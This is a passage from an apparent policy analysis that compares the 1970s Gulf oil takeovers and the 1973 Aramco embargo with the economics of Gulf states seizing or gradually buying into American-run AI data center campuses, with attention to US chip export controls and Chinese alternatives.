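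By the end of January the talks were close to collapse. The State Department held that it could not judge whether the companies' offer was reasonable, and that if the companies had to break off negotiations, "that is for them to decide". The companies settled with the Gulf states in February, adding 35 cents a barrel to the posted price and raising the tax rate from 50 to 55 percent. In April, Libya used those terms as the starting point for better ones.

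The Sharing Agreement lasted longer. In October 1972 Irwin expected the other companies to support Bunker Hunt, whom Libya was pressing to sell half his business at net book value. The smaller companies feared they would be next, and the larger ones feared that a sale on those terms would destroy their settlement in the Gulf. Hunt held out and lost the business, while Occidental, which depended heavily on Libyan oil, gave in to Libya's demand for a majority. Sharing oil could temporarily replace lost production but not a lost concession, so the companies with the most to lose in Libya had good reason to settle separately.

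### Aramco and the embargo of 1973

In October 1973 the Saudi government owned a quarter of Aramco and American companies owned the rest. The government ordered Aramco to stop supplying the United States, and Aramco obeyed.

The oil companies had tried to prevent the embargo. On October 12, six days into the Arab-Israeli war, the heads of Aramco's four American owners warned Nixon in a letter that more military aid to Israel would bring retaliation from Arab oil producers. On October 17 Arab oil ministers agreed to cut production by at least 5 percent a month. Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in military aid to Israel on October 19, and the next day Saudi Arabia halted all oil shipments to the United States.

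On October 21, Yamani ordered Aramco to reduce production, send nothing to the United States and keep track of where each cargo went. The ban also covered fuel for American forces abroad, even if a refinery in another country had made it from Saudi oil. Americans ran Aramco, but the company enforced the embargo against the United States until it ended in March 1974. Saudi production fell from more than 8 million barrels a day in September to just over 6 million in November.

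Frank Jungers later said that Aramco obeyed to avoid nationalization. It had a large profit to lose, which Time's *Shadow over Aramco*, published shortly after the war, put at more than 50 cents a barrel on 7.3 million barrels a day, or at least $1.3 billion a year. Refusing would not have got oil to the United States, because the Saudis could have closed the ports. Jungers also told the magazine that Aramco, with the Saudi state as a part-owner, could "hardly take sides" in the coming talks on a larger Saudi stake.

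Washington had no standing arrangement that could override the Saudi order. The oil companies had made no formal commitment to ship oil to the United States, even in an emergency. State Department officials told GAO that overriding the companies' contracts with foreign customers could harm American refineries abroad and seriously damage relations with allies.

The companies softened the embargo. The Saudi order applied only to Saudi oil, so they sent more non-Arab oil to the United States and more Arab oil to other customers, which spread the shortage among the importing countries. The Saudi government could command the operator on its own territory, but it had much less control over what Aramco's owners did elsewhere.

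A host state could give similar orders to the American operator of an AI campus without owning any of the company. For this to work, the state would need to make a credible threat to close the site, and the operator would have to prefer obeying to leaving.

### What Washington can attach to a chip

American export controls existed in the 1970s, but no American product was as hard to replace in a working oilfield as advanced AI chips are in a data center. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a license to export these chips from the United States, to re-export them from another country, or to change their user or use within the country where they already are (an "in-country transfer").

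Washington can attach conditions to a license. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), a study for a Georgetown University research center, expected licenses for the Gulf to ban Chinese technology and staff and to require activity logs, audits and access for American inspectors. Oil companies in 1972 had no such obligations to Washington.

The first large test was a data center in the UAE that Microsoft operates inside G42's buildings. The US government approved chips for it in September 2024, with limits on who could enter and use the site. Microsoft and G42 had also signed an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement", which is between the two companies, although both governments helped shape it. A joint committee is meant to meet every quarter to check compliance, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the UAE's courts. The agreement appears to cover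 only systems that Microsoft operates, and in October 2025 Chavez found no equivalent for Stargate UAE.

The two governments made their own agreement in May 2025. The UAE promised to prevent the diversion of American technology, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce, and the two sides agreed to strengthen checks on who uses the computing. The UAE has since reaffirmed its promise to make matching investments in American data centers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

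Yamani had proposed a similar exchange for oil in September 1972. Saudi Arabia would get favored access to the American oil market and invest in refining and sales there, and the United States would get a more secure supply. Washington did not take up the offer. GAO explains that the State Department avoided special oil deals with Eastern Hemisphere countries because such deals would cause trouble with allies that needed the same oil. Allies have less reason to object to the agreement with the UAE, because the United States is now the supplier.

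Chavez found no comparable agreement with Saudi Arabia in October 2025. The next month, during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington, the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI. They agreed that the kingdom would get access to American systems and that the technology would be protected from foreign influence. In a Middle East Institute report, *From Crude to Compute*, Soliman (2025) argues for a formal agreement with all six Gulf monarchies, because the United States needs their energy and capital and they need American chips.

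### The rules at the end of 2026

On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department stopped requiring licenses for AI chips going to named recipients in the UAE (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates Under the Export Administration Regulations*, Federal Register, 2026). The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027 unless renewed.

| Recipient | License needed for advanced AI chips? |
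|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No |
| G42 and its affiliate Core42 | No, until April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, in the UAE | No |
| MGX | Yes, with a promise of favorable review |
| Other companies in the UAE, including state-owned ones | Yes, unless Commerce adds them to the list |
| Humain and other recipients in Saudi Arabia | Yes |

*US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, explains that the Commerce Department must approve each recipient by name, although some press reports suggested that the whole country could now buy chips freely. A company can ask to join the list, and the Commerce secretary is supposed to decide within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

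The goodwill of Gulf states still influences American policy, as it did in the 1970s. The UAE is now in the group of countries, mostly close American allies, that get the easiest export treatment. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, notes that the UAE is the only member outside the international export control regimes, and that neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia is in the group. The official reasons for including the UAE were, among others, its help in the war against Iran and its investments in the United States, valued at more than $1 trillion.

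Unless G42 becomes an American company, it must apply again to keep its exemption after that date. The list covers all the American companies' subsidiaries, but G42's entry names only one, G42 Cloud. It doesn't mention Khazna, which is developing the Abu Dhabi campus. This may not matter if Khazna only provides the building, but it could if Khazna took over the chips.

The exemption also covers transfers within the UAE. If Oracle owned chips on the campus, it could sell them to G42 or a government agency without an American license, provided every end user was on the list. A sale to a state-owned company such as Mubadala would still need a license, as would a sale to Humain in Saudi Arabia. A negotiated takeover of chips in the UAE by the most obvious buyers would therefore no longer require an export license.

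The exemption does not override American restrictions on particular users and uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued in May, clarifies that a company needs a license for advanced chips, wherever it is located, if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

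These companies could still rent computing from somebody else's data center. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricted this too. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), a supplier needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides these companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of a chip's calculating capacity. This is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, and a tiny part of a large campus.

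The November rule also threatens penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, so Washington could punish a host government as well as a company. It could restrict the country's imports, require new chip licenses, downgrade its export status or blacklist companies. In the 1970s, Washington's main stated penalty was cutting off aid, which the oil states mostly did not receive.

### Chips that have already arrived

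Washington can stop future chip shipments much more easily than it can take back chips already delivered. If Stargate UAE needs about 500,000 chips and receives 100,000 a year, a cutoff after one year would leave it with a fifth of its planned capacity, and a cutoff after four years would leave it with four-fifths. The threat of a cutoff therefore weakens as the campus fills up, except to the extent that the owner needs replacement chips.

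American rules cover some uses of chips already installed. Under the November rule, an owner may need a license if it starts renting a large amount of computing to Chinese companies, even if it wasn't involved in the original sale. Data centers that were already doing this have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Even for installed chips, then, the stated penalty mainly concerns later shipments.

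In *Silicon Statecraft* (2025), a War on the Rocks essay, the American special operations veteran Kody McKinley is more optimistic about control after delivery. He argues that Washington has "real veto power" because it can audit or revoke access to models and to the systems that run a data center. But he also recommends tracking where chips are and writing contracts that automatically reduce a partner's computing after a violation, which suggests that these measures weren't standard in 2025. The July 2026 rule doesn't require them of approved chip recipients in the UAE, so any such duties would have to come from other agreements.

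Export controls would also be a poor defense against an order like the one Aramco received. They restrict who may use the chips but do not require an operator to keep serving American customers, so an operator could obey a host's order to cut off the United States without breaking a chip license. In the UAE, such an order would go against the 2025 agreement, which reserves the campus's computing for American cloud companies and approved providers. Washington could retaliate by withholding further chips, an option it did not have in 1973.

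### A policy that keeps changing

A threat to withhold chips is also less convincing if the policy behind it may soon change. In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with different rules for different groups of countries, and controlled exports of some models' weights, the learned numbers that make a trained model work. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and repealed most of it in November 2026, including the control on model weights.

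Policy toward the UAE changed just as much within one administration. In one year, the Commerce Department went from planning to allow G42 no chips to dropping its license requirement.

Domestic politics could reverse this. Some officials had opposed licenses for G42 because it might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the new rule leaves no room for that debate within the administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, attacked the exemption, saying the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49 percent of a Trump crypto company. The July rule took effect the day the government announced it, without a public comment period, and a later administration could probably withdraw the exemption just as quickly.

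This uncertainty gives the Gulf states a reason to keep Washington friendly, but also to buy chips early and look for other suppliers, including Chinese ones. McKinley thinks slow reviews under Biden had already given China's Huawei an opening in the region. Washington therefore has to be careful with its main source of power over the campuses, because the more often it withholds chips, the more reason its partners have to find a substitute.

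## Does the logic of the oil takeovers hold for AI campuses?

At late-2026 prices, a Gulf state would probably lose money by taking over an American-operated AI campus. The oil states gained a resource that kept its value for decades and had many buyers, whereas a campus's chips lose their book value within about six years, and the state would need foreign suppliers to replace them. A takeover would look more attractive if American companies owned the chips, if chips improved more slowly, or if China could export good ones in large numbers.

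### Where the value comes from

In January 1973, a barrel of Saudi Arabia's main grade of oil cost 11 cents to produce and sold for about $2.15. Nearly all of its value came from the oil itself, which lay under the host's land.

Cheap energy is the main natural resource that a Gulf state brings to an AI campus, but energy is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI has modeled a typical 1-gigawatt data center owned and run by a large American cloud company. According to the Chinese finance site JRJ, which published the main figures in November 2026, the equipment and buildings cost about $7.6 billion a year and running the site costs another $900 million. Servers account for $5 billion of the total and energy for $594 million, or about 7 percent, while land costs $13 million.

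These figures cast doubt on a Saudi estimate, cited by Marks, that the kingdom's low power prices cut a data center's lifetime cost by 30 percent. Halving the energy bill in Epoch AI's model would save only about $300 million a year, or 3.5 percent. The Saudi estimate may leave out the chips, which cost much the same anywhere.

The host also contributes more than the price of its power suggests. American developers face slow permits and crowded power grids, so a Gulf site may be valuable mainly because it can open sooner. In *Adding It Up*, an analysis of AI companies' filings, Collins (2026) reports that a gigawatt of computing rents for about $40 billion a year on contracts of three to six months, and for between a quarter and just under half of that on five-year contracts. Even at the lowest of these prices, $10 billion a year, the rent lost to a one-year delay would equal the cost of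 17 years of electricity.

The Gulf states also bring capital, which King Abdulaziz did not have in 1933. But the chips, the leading models and many of the customers still come from abroad. The Atlantic Council's *American AI leadership can open a new chapter for Middle East integration* describes both Stargate UAE and Humain's project in Riyadh as relying largely on American technology. A state that took over a campus would get the chips already inside it, but it would have no claim to the next generation of chips or to OpenAI's models.

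### How long the asset lasts

Saudi Arabia's first commercial oilfield, found in 1938, was still producing when the state bought into Aramco 35 years later. Data center equipment has a much shorter life.

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper, that a 1-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. He calculates that IT equipment, mostly AI chips and the servers that hold them, makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a 200-megawatt campus. Epoch AI estimates that a 1-gigawatt campus costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for IT hardware. The research firm Bernstein estimates $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the type of chip, according to the Chinese finance site Eastmoney.

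If IT equipment also makes up two-thirds of the larger campus's cost, it costs $27.3 billion. The table is based on the assumption that the owner writes off the IT equipment in equal yearly amounts over six years, and the buildings and power equipment over 25 years.

| Book value, $ billion | At opening | After 3 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and other IT equipment | 27.3 | 13.7 | 0 |
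| Buildings, land and power equipment | 13.7 | 12.0 | 10.4 |
| Whole campus | 41.0 | 25.7 | 10.4 |

If the owner wrote off the IT equipment over five years instead, only $10.9 billion of its value would remain after three years. In either case, about a quarter of the campus's original book value would be left after six years, all of it in buildings, land and power equipment. At Stargate UAE, the host's side already owns the buildings.

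Book value is only a rough guide to what an asset is worth. In the 1970s, the oil companies' book value was far too low because it left out the oil. Chips may also be worth more than their book value, since they keep working after the owner has written them off. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek is serving customers on Huawei's Ascend 950. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) calculated for Epoch AI that this chip is only about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. So chips much slower than the newest ones can still do paid work.

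Seized chips are much less useful to a host that wants to build leading models. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for three years, the largest site would have about 35 times the capacity of today's largest. A campus that received no new chips would fall far behind even if every machine in it kept working.

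Chips also lose value while they are idle. When the companies boycotted Iran's oil in 1951, most of it stayed in the ground and Iran could sell it later, but unused computing time can't be recovered. At the write-off rate in the table, a campus that sat idle for a year would earn nothing while its chips lost $4.6 billion in book value.

### Could a Gulf company run the machines?

A data center needs few people to run it. Epoch AI's model includes $40 million a year for labor at a 1-gigawatt site. Assuming each worker costs $200,000 a year, that pays for 200 people. Aramco had about 38,000 employees when the Saudi state completed its purchase of the company. A Gulf government could try to hire 200 specialists from abroad without waiting for its own universities to train them.

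Gulf companies also have some experience running AI chips. G42's cloud business does so in the United Arab Emirates and the United States. In Saudi Arabia, Humain is to operate its own Nvidia sites, according to Chavez, who expects it to own and run everything from the building to the software. If these sites work well for large customers, it will be much harder to argue that a Gulf campus needs an American operator.

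There are two reasons for doubt. Phenomenal World reports that the Gulf's AI companies are short of skilled staff despite offering huge pay packages. The work is also harder than replacing broken servers. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, and Somala and Bye explain that performance at that scale depends on how quickly the chips communicate and how well the software coordinates them. Each new generation of chips changes part of this work. Kobrin's study of manufacturers found that companies in fast-changing industries kept their bargaining power for much the same reason.

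Gulf researchers have shown that they can adapt other people's models. Abu Dhabi's AI university worked with G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras on a reasoning model called K2 Think, according to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* (2026). They started from Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Adapting a model is useful experience for a host country that wants to run services without OpenAI, but it is much easier than developing a leading model from scratch.

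Hosting data centers doesn't teach a country to develop the technology itself. Marks compares Ireland, which has hosted American cloud companies for decades without developing much technology of its own, with Singapore, which spent 30 years building up universities and chip-design companies. The Saudi government avoided this problem in oil by buying Aramco along with its staff. Abu Dhabi cannot buy OpenAI or Oracle in the same way, so a takeover there would depend more on what local companies had learned.

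A Gulf company could probably learn within a few years to keep an existing cluster running, but equipping the next one without help from the American suppliers would be much harder.

### Who else would buy the computing?

Iran could not profit from its oil in 1951 because almost nobody would buy it. A Gulf state that took over an AI campus might have a very large group of alternative customers in Chinese AI companies, which are short of chips and already rent a great deal of computing abroad.

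A South China Morning Post report, cited by the Russian trade site ServerNews in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), put China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100 chips in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That growth of 1.8 million would more than fill Stargate UAE, which at a full gigawatt would provide about 1.25 million H100-equivalents, assuming it held 500,000 of Nvidia's newer chips and each did the work of 2.5 H100s.

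But that forecast came out before the US government restricted remote access in November 2026. If a host took over a campus and rented it to Chinese companies, Washington would have another reason to cut off the host's supply of chips. Humain has said it won't build on Chinese technology, but Marks points out that this doesn't rule out Chinese customers.

Local demand would be a safer substitute. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible export business for the UAE, according to EconoTimes. Marks thinks customers in the Gulf will be reliable but may be too few to fill even Humain's planned 1.9 gigawatts. A campus that lost its American users would probably find some local and Chinese customers but still have a lot of empty space.

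It is also unclear how quickly the Americans could leave. Marks argues that a data center's tenants are more tightly bound to their landlord than oil buyers were to their supplier, because the tenants' data, models and customer connections are on the site. He also writes that inference, the everyday running of finished models for users, moves easily to wherever it is cheaper, though training is harder to move.

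The Iran war provided a small test. Winston Ma, a New York University law professor who defended the Gulf's building plans in Semafor in April 2026, wrote that Iranian strikes had affected three of the region's 233 data centers and that the operators had rerouted the work. But Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted that September. American users could move out of a Gulf campus, but moving would hurt some of them badly, which gives the host more leverage than the oil comparison suggests.

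### What China could supply

*Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) urged Washington to drive a hard bargain with the Gulf. It argued that the Gulf had no better offer from China, because Chinese companies could not make enough advanced chips for their own country, let alone export them at scale. Eighteen months later, China offers a Gulf host much better software than it did then, but its supply of chips is still small.

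Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia. Each of its Ascend 950s has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300. From these figures, Somala and Bye calculate that Nvidia will produce roughly 25 times as much computing capacity as Huawei. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind through 2030, mainly because export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

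Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could handle, then worked out how many chips would fit. They estimated that the campus had about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site had about 14 times as much computing capacity. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would have about three times as much as Horinger if they held the expected 100,000 Nvidia chips.

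Replacing the chips in all of Stargate UAE would take at least 2.5 million Ascend 950s, well over a year of Huawei's output, and Chinese customers want those chips too. DeepSeek, the software company closest to Huawei, may soon need more of them. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's technology by 2027 or 2028.

Smaller purchases are more realistic. TechNode also reported in December 2026 that Huawei's cloud business was offering Ascend 950 computing overseas. The chips work for inference. In a two-hour sample that DeepSeek released on December 1, its V4.1 Flash model typically began to answer in 277 milliseconds and then produced about 138 tokens (short pieces of text) per second per request. DeepSeek chose the sample, and its system had already stored most of the input from earlier requests, which made the responses faster.

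The same release may matter more for a host that already has American chips. DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve the model, and that software also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation G42 is buying. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) lists GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 among other strong Chinese models with open weights, which anyone with enough chips can run. After a takeover, a host could therefore run Chinese models on the seized Nvidia machines, and it would find OpenAI's models much easier to replace than Nvidia's chips.

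The two main hosts have different access to Chinese help. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, according to The Straits Times, and G42 has removed its Huawei equipment. Saudi Arabia kept Huawei in its mobile network, and Phenomenal World notes that Aramco has used DeepSeek's models in its own data centers. Yacoubian and Zabin, in their CSIS essay, call China a viable alternative for both countries. That seems right for models and modest amounts of computing, but too strong for a gigawatt campus.

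The Gulf states have also looked to Europe. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in the French AI developer Mistral, though *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* argues that European companies can't yet replace everything American companies supply.

### Why would a host want control?

Poor rulers had signed the oil concessions decades before the takeovers, which gave later governments an obvious grievance, but the Gulf states asked for the AI campuses. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, who oppose large deals, write that the region's leaders had pleaded with American officials for chips since late 2023. When the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the Abu Dhabi campus, it listed G42 as the head of the consortium. A government that recently helped design and pay for such an arrangement would struggle to portray it as a colonial relic.

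A Gulf government could still come to resent the terms on which it gets American technology. *The Gulf sovereignty paradox* describes how G42 had to give up Chinese partners before it could get American chips and models, so that an apparently sovereign project needed foreign permission. Secrecy is also a practical concern. If a national oil company uses an American-run AI service to plan its trading, its questions may reveal how much oil it expects to produce and how it is hedging against price changes. American law can require American operators to hand over such records even when the servers are abroad. No Gulf government has publicly called this risk a threat to its sovereignty, but it is a better reason to want local operators than the price of the buildings.

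Phenomenal World instead argues that Gulf rulers invest in American AI partly to give Washington a stake in protecting them. A ruler who wants protection would gain little by expelling the companies meant to secure it. This resembles the security explanation for why Abu Dhabi kept its oil partners, and the Iran war strengthens the argument. But the war could also push rulers toward expelling the companies if they conclude that American protection is worth less than they paid for it.

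The Gulf states are also less united than they were in 1972, when Yamani negotiated for several of them together. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are building competing AI industries and have not pooled their bargaining power with American suppliers. Rivalry encouraged oil takeovers once the first state had succeeded, but the first state to take over an AI campus could lose its share of chips to its neighbor.

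### The published argument over Gulf computing

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, fellows at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, warned against unlimited chip exports just before Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025. They argue that such exports would give autocratic governments with growing ties to China power over the most important technology of the century. If one American developer used cheap Gulf electricity and money, they argue, its rivals would feel pressure to follow. Moving AI infrastructure there would create a dependency that "could last just as long and be just as destructive" as the one on Middle Eastern oil.

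They also deny that the United States needs Gulf energy. In their view, the main obstacle at home is permits, and Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway have plenty of power if American projects stall. They would let American companies build some data centers with G42 but keep the largest and most advanced ones out of the region. Gulf companies would get only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best.

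This warning doesn't depend on a takeover. The Saudi state owned only a quarter of Aramco when it ordered the 1973 embargo, which it could do because the oilfields were on its territory. The warning is weaker on scale, because the United States would depend less on Gulf data centers than it did on foreign oil. The United States will have 56 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2026, according to Everlyn and colleagues. All five gigawatts planned in Abu Dhabi would equal about 9 percent of that, and Stargate UAE less than 2 percent. In 1973 the United States imported 35 percent of its oil. A single developer could still depend heavily on one Gulf campus, because the 56 gigawatts include many ordinary data centers that are unsuitable for training large models.

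Defenders of the deals reply that the Gulf will build AI with or without the United States. A Foreign Policy essay excerpted by the Middle East Institute argues that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have shown a clear preference for American technology by buying it and investing in American sites. If Washington turned them away out of suspicion, it would leave a vacuum "that China will be quick to fill." The institute's own report, *From Crude to Compute*, expects that a Gulf AI industry that uses American technology will help American companies compete with China in Africa and South Asia as well.

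Others put more weight on the influence the deals bring. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* describes the deals as a chance to tie the Gulf states to American technology and direct their money toward American AI. McKinley, in War on the Rocks, thinks American-backed AI sites could become "harder to dislodge than a forward operating base."

Both sides' arguments depend on what China can export. As long as Huawei can't supply a gigawatt campus, Washington can demand strict terms, as Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy want, without much risk that China will take its place. The defenders' warning becomes more convincing as Chinese chips improve. But better chips would also make it easier for a host to do without the Americans, which would weaken McKinley's claim that the sites are hard to dislodge.

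Ma argues that investors can rely on the Gulf's data centers because governments treat them as essential national infrastructure, with the same security priority as energy. That is a good reason to expect the states to protect the sites, but it is awkward for American operators because governments came to think about oil the same way before they took it over.

### What a takeover would gain or lose

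In the takeover inequality, a host gains only if (q − s)V is greater than C + L, meaning that the extra value it keeps from the business must more than cover compensation and retaliation. Suppose a state takes over a full 1-gigawatt AI campus three years after it opens, when its chips have three years left. American companies own the chips and a local company owns the buildings.

| Term | Value | Where it comes from |
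|---|---|---|
| V, value of the chips' remaining work | $42 billion | Three years of rent at $15 billion, from the middle of Collins's range for five-year contracts, less about $1 billion a year in running costs |
| s, host's present share | One-third | Assumed equal to the share of buildings and power in Van Nieuwerburgh's costs |
| q, share of V the host keeps after a takeover | 80% | Assumed; it covers worse operation and lower rents |
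| C, compensation | $13.7 billion | Book value of the IT equipment after three years |
| L, retaliation | $14 billion | Assumed; half of the host's income in the following six years |

L is based on what the host would receive if the Americans stayed. They would replace the chips at their own expense as they wore out. At the same rents, the host would keep receiving a third of $14 billion a year, or $28 billion over the next six years. The table assumes that the host would lose half of that $28 billion if it could no longer get American chips.

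Before retaliation, the host's gain is:

(0.80 − 0.33) × $42 billion − $13.7 billion = $5.9 billion

After retaliation, the gain becomes a loss of $8.1 billion. Changing who owns the chips or how well the host can run them gives these results:

| Case | Before retaliation | After retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| American companies own the chips; host keeps 80% | +$5.9 billion | −$8.1 billion |
| American companies own the chips; host keeps 60% | −$2.5 billion | −$16.5 billion |
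| Host owns the chips and already receives 90%; keeps 80% after a takeover | −$4.2 billion | −$18.2 billion |

In the last row, the host would owe no compensation, because it would be taking over only the operation of its own machines. It also has the least to gain from a takeover. G42's position with its first chips is probably closest to this case. Such a state could gain more by raising the rent than by expelling its tenants.

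Where American companies own the chips, the result depends mainly on the assumption about later supplies. In the first row, a takeover pays only if the host loses less than about 21 percent of its later income. The host's skill matters less, since cutting q from 80 to 60 percent costs the host $8.4 billion, compared with the $28 billion of later income at stake. Rents also matter less, but if they were $10 billion a year, the takeover in the first row would lose about $1.1 billion even without retaliation.

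The timing is also the opposite of Vernon's obsolescing bargain, in which an oil company became more vulnerable as the host learned the business. A campus owner is most exposed just after installing new chips, although the host knows least about running them then. If the host could run the site equally well, it would gain $11.9 billion by taking over on opening day, not counting losses from retaliation. The gain would fall to $5.9 billion after three years and to nothing after six.

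This calculation excludes interest and values the campus only at the rental price of its computing. A government might accept a loss for secrecy, prestige or control in wartime. The Gulf states had such motives in the 1970s too, but their last oil purchases also paid for themselves quickly, whereas taking over an AI campus for the same reasons would be much more expensive.

### What could reverse the result

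Slower chip progress would do the most to make campuses resemble oilfields. If chips stayed useful for ten years and the owner wrote them off over the same period, a state that took over after three years would get seven more years of work from them. In the first case above, it would gain $26.6 billion before retaliation and $12.6 billion after the same $14 billion loss. That loss would also begin in seven years instead of three. Huawei's four-year lag would matter less too, because new chips would differ less from those designed four years earlier.

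Better Chinese supplies could have the same effect without any slowdown. A host would need only enough Chinese chips to keep about four-fifths of its later income, even if they were worse than Nvidia's. On Somala and Bye's forecast, a host is unlikely to manage this before 2030 at a gigawatt site, but could do so sooner at a small one. Retaliation might also be milder than the example assumes if Washington needed the Gulf's goodwill, as it did in the 1970s.

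Scarce electricity would strengthen the host's position, but it wouldn't necessarily lead to a takeover. If developers had plenty of chips but not enough electricity to run them, a site with a working power supply would be worth much more, and a host that lost one tenant could quickly find another. This would raise q. The host could also use its stronger position to demand a higher rent, much as the Gulf governments raised oil taxes in 1974. That would raise s and leave the host less to gain from a takeover.

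Power could also run short inside the UAE if the Abu Dhabi campus reached its full size. The government would then have to decide how to divide electricity among foreign AI companies, homes and factories, and it could do so without owning any chips.

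## What would a gradual, negotiated takeover of an AI campus look like?

In the previous calculation, when American companies owned the chips, the loss came from retaliation for a sudden takeover. A host could try to avoid retaliation by copying Yamani: ask for a share, pay for it, increase it on a schedule and leave the American companies enough business to make them stay. No Gulf government has announced such a plan for an AI campus. But most parts of the 1972 agreement would be fairly easy to adapt, and China, France and the United States have already brought foreign digital services under local control in similar ways.

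### From barrels to computing hours

| Oil arrangement | Nearest AI equivalent | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the concession | Share in the company that owns the chips | Chips need replacing every few years |
| Participation crude | Guaranteed share of compute | Unused computing time is lost |
| Buy-back | Leasing that share to the American user | Compute has no official price |
| Service agreement | Paid operation by the former owner | The models stay outside the deal |
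| Updated book value | Depreciated cost of the chips | The price falls quickly with age |
| Royalties and taxes | Rent for buildings and charges for power | A contract sets most of them |
| Posted price | None | Rents vary widely with the length of the contract |
| Oil in the ground | None | The site's power supply is the closest thing, and the host already controls it |

Oil partners could divide their output by the barrel, but a computing cluster is harder to split. If the host reserved half of a cluster, it would halve the largest training job that either side could run. The partners could divide the time instead, with each using the whole cluster for part of the year. Inference is easier to share because it consists of many small requests that any part of the site can handle.

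The host would also need customers immediately, because it can't store computing time. Leasing most of its share back to the American user would solve this, as the buy-back did for states that had no oil customers of their own.

The two sides would find it difficult to agree on a lease-back price. Rents vary so much with the length of the contract that they would probably tie the price to recent contracts of a similar length. Marks writes that Saudi Arabia is considering a state-backed computing platform that would help it shape and stabilize long-term prices, much as OPEC does for crude oil. Such a platform would be the nearest thing to a posted price. But the United States already has more than nine times the data center capacity that Humain plans for 2034, so the Saudis could hardly set a world price.

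The oil precedent fits AI models least well. A share in the chips gives the host no right to the software running on them, so the agreement would have to specify what happens to a model's weights when the machines holding them change owner. Marks thinks Saudi Arabia has attracted far more inference work than training partly because the law on this is unsettled.

Export licenses, by contrast, have no counterpart in the oil agreements, which Yamani and the companies could settle between themselves.

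### A hypothetical 1-gigawatt campus

In this invented example, a local company owns the buildings and supplies the power. An American company runs the site, owns 80 percent of the chips and uses most of the computing for its own models. The host owns the other 20 percent, matching the share of the UAE's chip imports that would reportedly go to G42. Under the agreement, the host's share rises to 51 percent over ten years, the same final share as in the 1972 oil agreement.

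The host leases 75 percent of its capacity back to the American company at first and 40 percent by the end. As in the previous section, chips for the whole campus cost $27.3 billion, and their owners write them off in equal amounts over six years. The partners replace all the chips after the sixth year at the same price. When the host buys used chips from its partner, it pays book value.

| | Opening | After 3 years | After 6 years | After 10 years |
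|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's share of the chips | 20% | 30% | 40% | 51% |
| Host's capacity (megawatts) | 200 | 300 | 400 | 510 |
| Leased back to the American company | 150 | 180 | 200 | 204 |
| Left for the host to use or sell | 50 | 120 | 200 | 306 |
| Total used by the American company | 950 | 880 | 800 | 694 |
| Host pays its partner for used chips | none | $1.4 billion | none | $1.0 billion |
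| Host pays suppliers for new chips | $5.5 billion | none | $10.9 billion | none |

After ten years the American company owns less than half of the chips but still uses 69 percent of the campus. Under the 1972 oil agreement, the companies also got more of the oil than they owned, because they bought back most of the states' oil.

The host pays its partner $2.4 billion for used chips and pays suppliers $16.4 billion for new ones. It pays its partner nothing in the sixth year, because the old chips have no book value left and the host buys 40 percent of their replacements. A host could therefore raise its stake without any formal transfer by buying a larger share of each new generation of chips, which would look like ordinary purchasing to outsiders.

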